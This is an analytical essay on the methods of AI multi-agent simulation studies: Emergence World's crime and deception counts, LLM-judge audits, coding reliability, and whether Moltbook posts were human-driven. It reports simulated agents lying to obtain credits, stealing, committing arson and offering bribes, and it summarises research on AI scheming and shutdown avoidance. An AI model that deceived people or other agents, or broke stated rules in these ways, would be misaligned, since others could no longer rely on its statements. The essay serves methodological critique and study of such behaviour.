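| Action | Each of three offences had a 2-in-12 chance of falling in the mixed town: (1/6)³ | 0.005 |
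| Agent | One Claude agent offended, and 2 of the 12 lived in the mixed town: 2/12 | 0.17 |
| Town | One of the two towns had offences by Claude agents: 1/2 | 0.5 |

The claim looks well supported only when calculated by action, and that calculation is the hardest to defend because Kade's three offences belonged to one episode. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora over the burning of Kade's home and then stole from Flora twice, and the second theft was hardly independent of the first.

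The town is the right unit to count, since the claim is about what happens when an agent lives among different neighbours. With one town of each kind, even a thousand offences by Claude agents in the mixed town would give the same 0.5, because a single pair of towns can't show how much Claude's behaviour varies between towns of the same kind. Three runs of each kind would still be very few. As Zheng and colleagues note about one of their smaller comparisons, three runs against three can't produce a two-sided P value below 0.10.

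The assumption of equal activity is also wrong for Kade, which took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. If Kade had been equally likely to offend on any action in either town, the probability of all three offences falling in the mixed town would have been (4,122/5,948)³, or about 0.33.

Correcting the calculation for all 12 agents requires the total number of actions in the Claude town, which Akkil and colleagues don't give in the preprint. If all ten agents there were as active as Kade, the chance calculated by action rises from 0.005 to 0.03. But they may have been more active than Kade, on average. Dividing the published crime count for each of the other four towns by its crime rate gives a rough number of actions for that town. Subtracting those from the total of 70,489 leaves about 36,000 for the Claude town, which would make the chance about 0.006.

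The logs would give the exact number of runs. The preprint describes them as released, but Akkil and colleagues list the full tool-call data as "coming soon" in the project's README. The README may be out of date, since it also describes the research paper as forthcoming.

Even if the mixed town did cause Kade's offences, "learn" is a poor word for what happened. An agent that had learned a norm of stealing would probably have kept stealing, but Kade committed no further offences. Lovely, the other Claude agent in that town, took about 4,000 actions without committing an offence. Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation, and the agents in the Claude town may never have had anything to retaliate against.

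One run is still enough to show that the retaliation can happen. A company that tests its agents only alongside well-behaved agents could miss it.

### Grok's crime rate fell in mixed company

The preprint also includes crime rates for the other three models. The percentages in this table are offences as a share of all actions.

| Model | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Offences in the mixed town |
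|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The Grok agents took 2,277 actions in the mixed town and committed 10 offences. At the rate from their own town, they would have committed about 105. The drop in Grok's rate is about a hundred times as large as the rise in Claude's. If Kade's three offences are evidence that good agents learn crime from bad ones, the drop in Grok's rate is much stronger evidence that bad agents behave better when they live with good ones.

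In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues suggest in passing that a mixture of models may partly limit escalation, but their numbered findings include only Claude's change for the worse. In the preprint, they also report Grok's improvement and attribute it to the influence of a "surrounding low-violation majority". Later in the same section, they praise the Claude agents for doing research while exposed to a "high-violation majority". Both phrases describe the mixed town, but the first fits the figures better, since eight of the town's ten agents committed only 21 offences between them.

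The evidence about Grok has the same weakness as the evidence about Claude, because it also comes from one town of each kind. In addition, each role in the mixed town belonged to only one model, so the data from that town can't separate the effects of role from those of model.

In the mixed town, Gemini controlled Flora, Mira and Anchor, while Grok controlled Genome, Anvil and Blackbox (the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist). Grok had filled all ten roles in the Grok town, so its crime rate may have fallen in the mixed town partly because Gemini took over combative roles such as Flora's and Anchor's. A fairer comparison would follow only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in both towns, but the preprint lists their offences only for the mixed town.

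Akkil and colleagues can partly answer this with Kade, whose offence rate was about fifty times as high in the Grok town (3.6%) as under Claude in the mixed town (0.07%). This gap is good evidence that the role text alone didn't determine how much crime an agent committed. But it covers only one of the ten roles, and Kade's neighbours changed along with its model. If neighbours matter as much as Akkil and colleagues believe, they could explain part of the gap. Assigning the models to different roles in several mixed towns would help separate the effects of role and model.

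### What "one representative run" can support

Akkil and colleagues write that each town's overall behaviour was consistent across "several" runs, but they don't say how many runs there were, how they chose the "representative" one to show, or how much the others differed from it.

Their statement does provide some evidence that the models differ. If the Claude town was orderly every time and the Gemini town was violent every time, chance is a much less plausible explanation for the contrast. Suppose that "several" means three runs per model, and that every Gemini run had more crime than every Claude run. If the two models behaved identically, this would happen in only one in 20 experiments on average.

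But "consistent" could cover a wide range of outcomes. The researchers labelled each town's overall outcome themselves, using definitions they call intentionally coarse, and they didn't always follow them. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", which they define as requiring an intact population, although all ten agents had died. Their definitions count losing more than half of the agents as collapse.

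The statement can't support exact figures such as 683 crimes, and it doesn't cover the behaviour of individual agents, so readers can't tell whether Claude agents committed crimes in the other mixed runs. The claim about bad company would be much stronger than the published run suggests if they did so in every mixed run, and much weaker if they did so in only one. The company could answer this with a short table of offences by model for every run.

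Choosing which runs to show can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose two models behave identically and each has three runs. A researcher who wants to make model A look more violent than model B can find a suitable pair of runs 95% of the time, failing only when all of A's runs are calmer than all of B's. There is no sign that Akkil and colleagues chose their runs this way, and "representative" implies that they picked typical ones. But they describe no rule for the choice, so readers have to trust their judgement.

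Other researchers have reported their runs more clearly. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a paper on a system for simulating social change, lists the number of runs for each experiment. It also says that three sets of economic forecasts rely on single runs because repeating them would have cost too much. *The Energy Society* (2026), an experiment on cooperation among agents struggling to survive, used five seeds per setting. Many results varied widely between runs, and the paper presents them only as evidence of possible dynamics.

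*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work. It compares 30 simulations of a technology forum, run with different seeds, with 30 separate 30-day periods on Voat, a real forum. It treats the variation between runs as part of the result, because a simulation that turns hostile only in some runs is different from one that is always mildly unfriendly.

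Emergence AI has since announced a second experiment. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, describes seven identical simulated worlds, each run by a different AI for 16 days. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The summary doesn't include the number of runs per world. If each world ran only once, the experiment would allow more comparisons between models than the first one did, but each comparison would be just as weak.

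### Striking episodes in a long log

Researchers and journalists also choose which episodes from a run to describe. Flora and Mira committed 91% of the mixed town's offences, including 53 of its 55 fires, so the town's crime count mostly reflects the behaviour of two agents, and perhaps their relationship. The OECD entry's title attributes "Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion" to "AI Agents" in general, but the self-deletion was by one of the experiment's 50 agents.

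A long log will usually contain something striking, whatever the agents are like. If each of n episodes has a chance p of looking striking, and the episodes are independent, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a log contains 1,000 independent episodes, each with a 1-in-200 chance of looking striking. The chance of at least one striking episode is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99%, and the average number is five. In a real log of a simulated town, one fire can lead to another, so striking episodes tend to cluster. This makes a run with no striking episodes somewhat more likely than the formula suggests, and makes eventful runs more dramatic.

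A single striking episode is weak evidence about how agents usually behave. It would be stronger if the researchers had said in advance what they were looking for and reported how often it happened. Akkil and colleagues describe Mira's vote for its own removal as "a milestone for multi-agent research", but they don't say how many other unusual acts would have seemed equally remarkable.

Selecting examples can make agents look better as well as worse. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions in the mixed town and made four predictions to be scored later. In the preprint, Akkil and colleagues present it as an example of constructive behaviour that short tests miss, but it was one of 360 public posts in that town. They sensibly do not rely on Lovely's figures, partly because the analysis covered only five agents.

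Rare behaviour can still be a serious risk when companies use agents on a large scale. If 1 in 200 episodes involved theft, a company whose agents ran a million episodes a year could expect about 5,000 thefts. To estimate that rate, the company would need a count from every run, including those without theft.

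## Who decided that an act was a crime, a lie or a romance?

The log of a simulated town contains commands and messages, and someone has to sort them into categories before anyone can count crimes or lies. Researchers call this step coding. In Emergence World, the designers did much of this sorting before the first run by choosing names for the commands. Akkil and colleagues count a crime whenever an agent successfully calls `punch_agent`, `steal_compute_credits` or `arson_building`.

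The commands do less than their names suggest. Arson makes a building burn for four hours, during which nobody can enter. Theft moves up to ten credits from one balance to another. The tool catalogue lists the effect of a punch as "Damages target", with no detail on what the target loses.

"Crime" is a fair label, because agents were informed in each command's description that the act was illegal or criminal. The count measures how often agents broke a stated rule, not injury or malice, which readers may also associate with the word.

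The emotional words have weaker support. An agent declares a relationship by choosing one of 20 labels, such as rival or romantic partner, and the other agent doesn't have to agree. To end a turn properly, an agent must supply a short phrase for its emotional state, and the prompt suggests "quietly content" and "mildly annoyed". Agents that sounded human were also partly following instructions about style. The prompt forbids them to mention their tools or inner workings in speech or thoughts, and it calls the store for their core beliefs a "soul".

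Journalists often replaced the company's words with stronger ones.

| What happened in the software | The company's description | A journalist's description |
|---|---|---|
| One agent chose the label "romantic partner" for another | A declared relationship | Shaastra: two agents "fell in love" |
| Mira voted for Mira's removal | "Self-Termination" | ThePrint: Mira "decided to commit suicide" |
| The GPT-5-mini agents let their energy run out | They "failed to take actions related to survival" | Angelo: they "forgot to prioritize their own survival" |

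"Forgot" is an odd explanation, since every prompt included the agent's energy score and a warning about running out. Live Science added a motive by writing in its headline that agents resorted to crime "to survive". That motive could directly explain only the 24 thefts among the mixed town's 237 offences in the preprint, because agents can buy energy with stolen credits but gain no credits from punches or fires.

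### What if the commands had neutral names?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to test how much a result depends on its story. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In some studies, researchers told a model both to complete a task and to shut itself down, and reported that it sometimes avoided shutdown. The paper proposes testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless subject. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend dessert A and then tell it that dessert B is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown result may only show how models handle conflicting instructions.

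Emergence World could run a similar test. In half the towns, `arson_building` would become `close_building`, described as closing a building for four hours and making everyone leave. The theft command would become `take_credits`, described as moving up to ten credits from another agent without its consent. The designers would also have to state what a punch does. All three commands would keep the same effects, and the rules would still prohibit them.

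| Result with neutral names | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Far fewer offences | The dramatic names encouraged the models to act out a crime story |
| About as many offences | The agents were responding to the effects of the commands, or disregarded the ban whatever the act was called |
| More offences | The alarming names had been a deterrent |

The last result would be the most worrying, because harmful commands in a company's software often have dull names. Names probably matter more to some models than to others. When Ye and colleagues described defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as exploiting another person, GPT-5.2 cooperated much more, but Claude's behavior hardly changed. Part of the gap in crime between the Claude and Gemini towns could therefore come from how each model responds to words like "arson".

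Researchers could also do this test without new runs by giving the commands neutral names in a copy of the existing logs. They could then show the original to some people who haven't heard of the experiment and the neutral copy to others, and ask both groups to describe what happened. If readers of the neutral log describe a property dispute and readers of the original describe a crime spree, much of the apparent crime comes from the command names.

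### Checking 81 accusations of deception

The simulation had no command for deception, so Akkil and colleagues had to look for it in what agents wrote. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. It read every logged action in batches of 50 and flagged 81 as deceptive. The team then checked every flag against the simulation's records, including the ledger of credit transfers, the votes and the log of actions.

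| Verdict | Flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 39 | Flora announced that a constitutional article was active, but it had failed in the vote |
| Declared experiment | 11 | In the Claude town, Anvil told Spark to publish a false claim as part of an experiment on the other agents |
| False flag | 14 | An agent complained that Anvil had stolen credits and committed arson, which was true |
| Could not be checked | 17 | An agent boasted of having rewritten the ledger |

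This audit is the best part of the preprint, and other researchers should copy it. Without it, Akkil and colleagues would have counted truthful reports of theft as lies. The judge received only one batch at a time, with only the first 300 characters of each action's details, so its input may not have included the theft that an agent was complaining about.

The judge also made more mistakes in some towns than in others. The audit found that four of the eight flags in the Grok town were false, compared with none of the 29 in the Claude town, so comparing raw flags would have been unfair to Grok. The judge's crime counts were unreliable too, because it could count a theft again when the thief recorded it in memory. It found 23 violations of all kinds in the GPT-5-mini town, which had only two crimes.

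However, the audit checked only what the judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many lies the judge missed. We know it missed some because a separate search for misinformation found three more false statements. Akkil and colleagues also warn that the judge belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini town, which may have biased it. A simple program could help by finding every message in which an agent states its balance and comparing the number with the ledger.

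Some verdicts are debatable. The boast about the ledger went into the "could not be checked" group, but Akkil and colleagues explain that no tool can alter the ledger, so the boast was false. One of the three extra false statements, about an agent called Lux, may have been an honest mistake. The team classes the statement as a fabrication because Lux never existed, but reports elsewhere that the town hall had marked a proposal to create Lux as implemented. An agent that relied on this official record could have made the statement in good faith.

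The team also looked for bribery and vote-buying, and the totals depend heavily on whether offers count. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the audit confirmed two vote-buying deals and no completed bribes. Even those two deals are doubtful under the team's definition, which requires a payment and a vote in return. One was a swap of votes with no payment, and in the other, the recipient refunded the money and didn't honour the deal.

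This log could support a headline about 25 corrupt offers or one about almost no corruption. The offers are probably more informative about the models than the completed deals are, since a deal also depends on the other agent. A company would want to know that its agent was offering bribes even if everyone refused them.

### Which town was the most deceptive?

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, so a ranking of the towns by safety depends on what the researchers count and how they count it. One false claim sent to five neighbours produces five flags, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the Claude town's 29 flags came from about six episodes. They therefore recommend comparing rates per action, but still use the raw count to say that the Claude town had the most deception.

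The next table makes the comparison by rate. The numbers of actions are rough estimates from the published crime counts and crime rates.

| Town | Confirmed deceptions | Actions (estimate) | Deceptions per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 | 36,000 | 5 |
| Mixed | 12 | 17,000 | 7 |
| Gemini | 5 | 13,000 | 4 |
| Grok | 4 | 4,000 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The Grok town has the highest rate and the Claude town the third highest. Counting the 11 declared experiments would raise Claude's rate to 8 and put it second. These rankings are unreliable because Grok's rate is based on four flags that could all belong to one episode. The evidence does show that agents with no recorded crimes still made false claims to get credits.

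The judge flagged nothing in the Claude town during the first nine days, so a one-week test would probably have recorded no dishonesty by the Claude agents either.

### Would another coder agree?

No record shows whether a friendship was a romance or whether a speech was manipulative, so researchers need other safeguards for the many categories like these.

One method is blind coding, in which the coder doesn't know which condition a text came from or what result the researchers expect. In Emergence World, the researchers could remove the names of the models and towns and shuffle the messages before anyone coded them. A coder who expects Grok to be violent then couldn't apply that expectation.

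Researchers can also mix in control transcripts from situations where the behaviour should be absent or no more common than usual. If a judge finds nearly as much "manipulation" in ordinary planning meetings as in the violent town, its count for the town is weak evidence of manipulation there.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, used a control of this kind on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They looked for posts that make strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as that agents face a common threat. They treated these claims only as text and assumed nothing about what agents experience. A language model found strong claims in 6.5% of posts about news events, such as court rulings and security breaches, and in 3.0% of 300 other posts from the same forums and days. Nearly half of the 6.5% can therefore be explained without the news events.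 But the model could see a label giving each post's event type, which may have influenced its verdicts.

Cha and Kim then had a second model code a sample of the posts without seeing the first model's verdicts. Their published figures imply these results for the 97 posts that both models coded:

| | Second model: strong claim | Second model: no strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| **First model: strong claim** | 19 | 31 |
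| **First model: no strong claim** | 0 | 47 |

The models agreed on 66 of the 97 posts, or 68%. That sounds fairly good, but two coders who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the PIMMUR auditors also used, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.680, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The first model labeled 50 posts "yes" (51.5%) and the second labeled 19 "yes" (19.6%). If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "yes" for 10.1% of posts and on "no" for 39.0%, so p_e is 0.491. Kappa is therefore (0.680 − 0.491) / (1 − 0.491), or about 0.37, which means the models' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

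Kappa matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 messages from Larkhill, the invented town, and each flags ten as lies, with none in common. They agree on 98% of the messages, but kappa is about −0.01, which means they agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

Agreement also fell as the questions required more interpretation. Cha and Kim's two models agreed with a kappa of 0.72 on whether a post refers to AI agents as a group, but only 0.41 on whether it makes a claim about what agents are owed or threatened by. Two coders might well disagree about whether two agents were in love, but they would almost never disagree about whether an agent called `arson_building`.

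A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, since two language models can make the same mistake. Cha and Kim had planned to compare the first model's codes with codes assigned by hand, but used the second model's instead. Where a ledger exists, checking the codes against it is better than comparing them with a second coder's.

### Can a chimpanzee or a chatbot mean what it seems to say?

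Scientists have argued before about how to describe a creature that produces human-like signs. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her sign language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she might have signed "water" and "bird" separately because she could see both.

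The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day act as an interpreter in the wild. Summerfield and colleagues recount that he changed his mind after recording Nim's sessions and analysing them systematically. The trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange, with no grammar.

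Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and too readily describes models in mental terms. In one of their examples, a study of models that cheat at chess defined "hacks" to include unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might also have just played badly.

The comparison with apes has limits. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI abilities are growing quickly while chimpanzees' are not, so a behaviour known only from anecdotes this year may be common next year.

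Their advice resembles a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under this rule, now known as Morgan's canon, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one is enough. The canon counts against saying that Flora and Mira "fell in love", because two models told to flirt and supplied with a list of relationship labels could produce the same log without any feelings.

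The canon is easy to misuse with language models, because "it only predicted the next word" can be said of anything a model does. It doesn't explain why the Claude town differed from the Gemini town, since both models predict words. A simpler explanation is useful only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as that arson will drop when the command has a neutral name.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended mental language on the grounds that we are entitled to treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires if this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. A chess player who asks what the computer "wants" with its queen is taking this stance, and needs no view on whether the computer feels anything.

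By this standard, "retaliation" is a reasonable word for Kade's offences in the mixed town, since all three targeted the agent that had burned down Kade's home. "Romance" needs a similar test. If the label meant anything in practice, Flora and Mira should have given each other more credits, or harmed each other less, than pairs that called themselves collaborators. It should be possible to check this in the released vote, transfer and action records.

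### What counts as a lie?

For safety, the important question about deception is whether people and other agents can rely on what an agent says. A false statement that wins credits does the same damage whether or not the agent experiences anything. On this view, checking statements against a ledger is enough to establish the kind of deception that matters.

Summerfield and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an agent deceives only if it misleads others while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. This standard isn't about consciousness. Emergence World partly meets it because each agent's prompt included its true balance, so an agent that claimed to have no credits had usually been given the correct number.

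The 11 declared experiments arguably meet the requirement best, since the agents stated in their plans that the claims were false. Akkil and colleagues set these cases aside because they couldn't decide whether an approved experiment should count as a violation. Psychologists also mislead volunteers in experiments, and we usually call that deception even when we think it is justified.

One of the audit's confirmed cases is less clear. In the Grok town, Mira announced that it was dying with 0% energy and begged for one credit while holding about 15. Akkil and colleagues ruled out an out-of-date prompt as the cause because Mira repeated the claim over a long enough period. But they also report that Mira never recharged. If Mira was close to death, it could have saved itself by going home and spending its credits. Either the claim about energy was also false, or the model had lost track of its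 money. Mira's energy scores at the time would help settle this.

In both cases, any neighbour that sent a credit was misled, but the remedies differ. A clearer display of the balance might help a confused agent, but it would not stop an agent that reads its balance correctly from reporting a different one.

Some safety researchers don't want to wait for such distinctions, because a scheming AI could be catastrophic and a false alarm would do little harm by comparison. Summerfield and colleagues reply that lowering the standard of evidence when the stakes are high encourages confirmation bias and damages the field's credibility. Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to. A company can restrict an agent's access to money because of one suspicious message, while its researchers still record the message as unexplained.

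## Were people behind what the agents did?

In Emergence World, a language model produced every agent's words, and readers could look up the prompt behind them. Readers of Moltbook could not be sure that a language model had written a post, or count on being able to see the prompt behind it. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook in late January 2026 as a forum laid out like Reddit, where only AI agents were supposed to post and people could only watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI assistant on their own computers.

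Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and founding Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion. An Associated Press story by Huamani (2026), *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, quoted Elon Musk as saying the site marked the "very early stages of the singularity". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was just as excited at first, but later called it a "dumpster fire".

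### Fake screenshots and an open database

Some of the most widely shared posts were never on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Harlan Stewart traced several viral screenshots and found that they led to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. Stewart works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI and has no obvious motive to play down alarming behaviour. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes some of the fakes, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Several posts about agents wanting to talk in private seem to have been promoting commercial services.

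A genuine post could also come from a person. The news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook's exposed database let anyone take control of any agent, and the security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, outsiders could post as any agent and edit existing posts until the site's developers fixed the problem on 1 February, after the most famous posts had appeared. The flaw's existence doesn't prove that anyone used it. Owners didn't need the flaw, because they could post their own text through an agent's account, and Moltbook couldn't check whether a model had written it.

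The database listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which Fortune (2026) repeated. The ratio is weak evidence for this. Gal Nagli, who led the investigation at Wiz, told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those accounts, the average for everyone else was about 29. Most registered agents had probably not posted or commented, since Li found only about 56,000 accounts among the posts and comments collected up to 10 February. An owner of 88 bots also may not have written any of their posts.

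### Typing, prompting and configuring

People can influence an agent's post in several ways, and each leaves the post as evidence of something different.

| What a person did | What the post can show |
|---|---|
| Faked a screenshot | Nothing about AI agents |
| Typed the text and posted it from an agent's account | Nothing about AI agents |
| Told the agent what to write about | The model will write this on request |
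| Told the agent to post whatever it liked | What the model tends to write on a site like this |
| Wrote the agent's personality file and left it running | How the model acts out that personality |

The last row applies to nearly every OpenClaw agent. Each time it wakes, the agent reads a set of text files, including SOUL.md for its personality and MEMORY.md for its history. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls this "delegated agency", because people write the instructions and software carries them out among other agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on SOUL.md and much less on how other agents respond. But some agents are allowed to edit SOUL.md, so its current text may not be what the owner wrote.

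Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the files stay on the owners' private machines and that nobody can read them from Moltbook.

Some of the influence came from OpenClaw and Moltbook rather than from the agent or its owner. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md template, which by April included the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents start discussions about AI life. An agent therefore had good reason to bring up consciousness even if its owner never mentioned it.

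### Looking for a heartbeat

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts alone. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. An agent left to itself should therefore post at regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post immediately makes those intervals irregular.

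For every account with at least five posts, Li listed the gaps between consecutive posts, dropped any shorter than a second, and calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

The standard deviation measures how widely the gaps spread around their average. Two invented accounts show how the calculation works.

| Gaps between posts, in hours | Average | Standard deviation | CoV |
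|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 | 4.05 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.2, 12, 0.5, 3.5 | 4.05 | 5.51 | 1.36 |

Both accounts post equally often on average, but only the first keeps to a schedule. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

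Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes, and attributed four of the themes to people. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all had irregular timing. The first account to post anti-human content had timing in the unclear range, but Li attributed that theme to people because its share of posts fell sevenfold after the site shut down and restarted. Li traced the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's instructions and reached no conclusion about talk of secret languages. In the paper's abstract, Li calls the viral narratives "overwhelmingly human-driven".

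### Irregular agents and regular scripts

Agents can post irregularly without human involvement. Lewis lists causes such as a laptop shutting down, an owner running out of credit with the model's provider, or an agent waking up and deciding not to post.

The last of these matters more than it might seem. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and has the same probability p of posting each time. Over a long period, its CoV will be:

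CoV = √(1 − p)

If an agent visits exactly on schedule but posts on only half of its visits, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is about 0.71, which is in the unclear range. It has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to be classified as autonomous. Skipped visits alone won't raise its long-run CoV above 1, but a two-day outage can.

Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either, because a simple script that posts the same advert every hour would have a CoV of almost zero. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although a four-hour heartbeat allows only six visits a day. Posting several times per visit would have made the gaps between posts uneven, so many of these accounts probably ran on some other schedule. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found no dominant four-hour rhythm in the site's comments, though different start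 times among the agents could have hidden one.

Li says in the abstract that timing converges with signs of human influence in the posts' content and the accounts' ownership. But the paper reports almost no association between timing and either one. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both content (in the discussion section) and ownership (in the methods section). Li calls this independence informative, but it means that content and ownership can't confirm that irregular accounts were under human influence.

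The paper also gives two overall shares of human-influenced accounts, 36.9% and 54.8%, apparently because Li merged two versions of the analysis. The lower figure matches the earlier version, which covered ten days and 7,807 accounts with at least three posts. The higher one covers fourteen days and accounts with at least five posts. Three posts give only two gaps, which can easily be similar by chance. Someone who posted three times at random would have about a 35% chance of a CoV below 0.5, which would make them look autonomous. The 54.8% figure uses longer histories, but it may have a more serious problem.

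### The shutdown that may have broken the measure

Li relies mainly on a natural experiment, an outside event that happens to separate two groups. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, according to Li, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts under human influence came back first, as one would expect if irregular timing is a sign of human influence.

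However, Li describes no step that removes gaps spanning the shutdown. An agent that posts exactly every four hours might have ten normal gaps and one of 44 hours. Its average gap would be 7.6 hours, with a standard deviation of 12.1 and a CoV of 1.58, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Even with 73 four-hour gaps, about as many as fit into the fourteen days, the 44-hour gap would keep the agent's CoV slightly above 1.

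If the analysis did include these gaps, any agent that posted on schedule every four hours before and after the shutdown would look human-influenced. Accounts that returned in the first six hours would look irregular because they had been away, whoever was controlling them, so the 87.7% could be an artifact of the calculation.

The shutdown itself is also uncertain. Li's start and end times are 68 hours apart, not 44. Wiz was still editing a post on the site about seven hours after the stated start. Eziz's archive contains an unbroken run of comments from early on 2 February, more than a day before the stated restart. The archive has an earlier gap of 41.7 hours in its comments, but it contains 38,166 posts from that period. If the site was never fully offline, there was no shutdown to serve as a natural experiment, and if it was, the long gaps may have distorted the classification.

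Li also measured autonomy in shorter periods, and the share of autonomous accounts ranged from 9.2% around the peak of publicity to 47.9% just after the restart. Li attributes the 47.9% to autonomous agents resuming before people did, an explanation that contradicts the claim about the first six hours. Short periods can make accounts look more regular than they are, so 47.9% may be too high, but the wide range still makes the overall figure of 15.3% unreliable.

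Li completed the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Li has released the code, so anyone could rerun the analysis excluding the gaps that span the shutdown.

### Does "overwhelmingly human-driven" follow?

Even if every label were correct, the conclusion would go too far. Li stresses that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the six accounts that started these themes had enough posts to classify. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random will include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so chance alone could easily produce this result.

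The first account to mention a theme also isn't responsible for every later post about it. Li counted 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness, and identified the first by searching for words such as "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it consistent with careful human writing, but language models easily produce essays like that.

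The author was apparently an agent called Dominus, which Lewis studied separately. That night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software was almost certainly posting the comments, although the owner could still have told Dominus to discuss consciousness.

The fall in viral themes after the restart is also ambiguous. Li takes it as a sign that people had been sustaining the themes. But "my human", a phrase Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, fell almost fourfold, more than consciousness, which fell by a factor of two and a half. Themes also lose popularity on forums that haven't been shut down.

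Li does show that nobody has established that the agents came up with the viral themes on their own. That is a good reason to reject headlines about agents founding a religion by themselves, but it doesn't justify claiming that people wrote the posts.

### The case that agents wrote much of it

The blogger Scott Alexander tried a more direct test. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, he reports that he asked his own agent to take part and that its comments were much like everyone else's. He also argues that comments appeared too quickly for people to have typed them all. His test shows that an agent can write a typical Moltbook comment itself, but it can't show who wrote a particular one. Alexander warns that any especially interesting post might have been a human's idea.

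He was more sceptical in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written after the site's first weekend, where his verdict was "not too real yet". He mostly meant that the agents' projects had few lasting effects, not that people had typed the posts. He guessed that the typical prompt was something like "write something interesting". He searched for owners' actual prompts and found only a handful, most of which asked the agent to go viral or be provocative. He also doubted the owner of the agent behind Crustafarianism, who said that it had started the religion "while I slept".

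Later studies support Alexander's point about speed. *Form Without Function*, an April 2026 study of Moltbook, found that half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post. But an account can post automatically without acting independently. In the earlier of Li's two datasets, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost entirely on one day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of one another. They look like a bot farm, which a person presumably set up.

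The agent eudaemon_0 shows how automation and human influence can go together. Lewis found that it once posted two comments less than a thousandth of a second apart, each more than 700 characters long, and argues that such patterns rule out human puppeteering. They do rule out live typing, but the agent's owner may still have been the reason it campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents. Astral Codex Ten notes that the owner had created an app for such messaging.

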